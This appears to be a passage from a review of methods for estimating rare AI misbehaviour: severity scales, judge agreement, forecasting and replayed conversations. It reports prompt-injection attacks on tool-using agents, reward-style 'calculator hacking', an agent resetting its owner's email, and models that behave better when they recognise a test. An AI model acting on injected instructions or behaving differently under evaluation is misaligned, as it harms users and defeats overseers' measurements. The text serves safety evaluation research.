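Testing for unlisted behaviour turns up both trivial and serious findings, so someone has to rate them. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) proposes a seven-level ordinal scale for agents that use tools.

| Level | Worst thing the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
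| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only its user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only its user |
| L4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Gave somebody new access or powers |
| L6 | Carried out a chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

Owiredu-Ashley tested agents that handled email, calendars and files while an attacker hid instructions in the data they read. One defence removed dangerous tools such as email, which cut the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent passed on the attacker's message by inviting an outside address to a calendar event. The usual measure missed this because it checked only for an email. The run was rated L4 on the severity scale.

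A program assigned the levels from records of the agents' actions. Three AI judges, but no humans, also rated 188 runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 92% of the sample fell into two levels that are easy to tell apart. According to the program, 94 of the 188 runs were L0 and 79 were L4. The sample had no L1 or L2 runs, one L5 run and three L6 runs. All three judges rated each of the L6 runs L4.

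The scale also has two weaknesses when used to rate unlisted behaviour. The program counts an action only if it serves the attacker's known goal, so it would miss cases with no attacker, such as the agent that reset its owner's email. L4 also covers too wide a range, from one unwanted calendar invitation to the leak of a whole customer database, much as the US military's top severity category covers both one death and a thousand.

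Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, rates medical advice from chatbots from 0 to 5. The rubric covers six kinds of risky language, such as instructions about treatment, doses and whether to seek urgent care. "Stop your insulin" scores 5, while advice to try a saline rinse scores 1. The overall rating is the highest of the six scores. Adding them would give a reply with one 5 the same total as a reply with five 1s, even though stopping insulin is more dangerous than any number of saline rinses. The rubric separately counts how many kinds of risky language appear, since the highest score doesn't show this.

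Doshi is less strict about the judges, averaging ratings from three AI models to score each kind of language. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 therefore produce the same score as 2, 2 and 2, whereas the medians would be 1 and 2.

The judges agreed more on some kinds of language than on others. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for the four kinds with clear verbal signs, such as doses. It was only 0.19 and 0.31 for overconfident claims and mentions of high-risk medicines, which needed more clinical judgement. Doshi relies on one of these two least reliable ratings for a main finding, that two of three medically trained models made more severe overconfident claims than their general counterparts.

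### What a clean result means

Suppose testers run 10,000 prompts and see nothing wrong. If a behaviour occurs independently on each prompt with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in the tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Expected occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 prompts | Over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
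| Once in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| Once in a million | 1% | 1,000 |
| Once in 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |

By the 3/*n* rule, the clean result is good evidence only against behaviours that occur in more than about 0.03% of prompts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts would almost certainly escape the tests, yet users would run into it about 1,000 times in a billion uses. A thousand rude replies would be a nuisance, but a thousand deleted company databases would be intolerable.

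Even this bound assumes that reviewers would recognise the behaviour when they saw it. Testers can write a check in advance for a listed behaviour, but they rely on a reviewer noticing that an unlisted one is odd. If reviewers notice only one occurrence in ten, 10,000 tests give only as much evidence as 1,000, and the bound rises to 0.3%. Nobody can measure that share for a behaviour nobody has thought of, but experiments with planted behaviours give a rough idea of it.

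OpenAI says its own audits can miss rare misbehaviour. After releasing GPT-5.4, it checked real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour, but Williams and colleagues put the detection threshold at about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if people send it often enough. To get more information from each test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each prompt produces a given harmful answer, even when this is far below 1%. They then study how the highest probabilities in a sample rise as more prompts are added.

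The researchers found that if a prompt produces the harmful answer with probability *p*, then −log *p* for the worst prompt falls by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. Then −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If this continues, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, although testers who asked each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest-risk prompts in the sample.

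Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous chemical or biological information. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but it could leave a developer unsure whether a prompt works 1% or 10% of the time. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the sample and that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most a thousandfold range, but a widely used model receives billions of prompts. In most experiments on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this took much less computation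 than checking for every possible harmful answer. A smaller experiment with a broader check also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs by working in stages. Suppose researchers want to know how often a model answers in more than 20,000 words. They might first find that 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 words. They would then search prompts similar to those, and might find that 10% produce more than 5,000 words. Among prompts similar to that second group, 5% might produce more than 20,000. Multiplying the three rates (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05) gives 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 model runs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often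 the behaviour occurs in real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are more common, and then corrects for the difference. With 500 samples for a given prompt, it can estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000.

These methods all require somebody to define the behaviour first, so they can't forecast one that nobody has described. They are promising for listed hazards that have no frequency data.

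### Prompts that differ from real use

More tests make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct a sample of the wrong prompts. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with one of Anthropic's older models, Claude 3 Haiku. In a benchmark it refused 98% of prompts about self-harm and 81% of sexual ones. In a public collection of real chats, sexual content was about 120 times as common as self-harm. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic was gives an estimated exposure about 1,000 times as high for sexual content. (One table in the review assigns this result to violent content, but the fuller data in its appendix show that it belongs to sexual content.)

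OpenAI's replay of real conversations reduces this problem without removing it. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for calculator hacking, the same behaviour that the method had caught in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test system and the real one, and have since changed the test system. Most other forecasts were much closer. Even so, the method was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8.

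Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only once a model can do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. A small trial with real users can therefore find hazards that a large set of old prompts would miss, but only if the early failures are mild enough to recover from.

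### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own earlier work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were among the obvious clues.

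Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the traditional alignment tests, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, it did so 0.018% of the time. Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure, so replaying seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test.

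Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise 100 and would misbehave in about one of those. The testers would estimate a rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, they would see no misbehaviour however many tests they ran.
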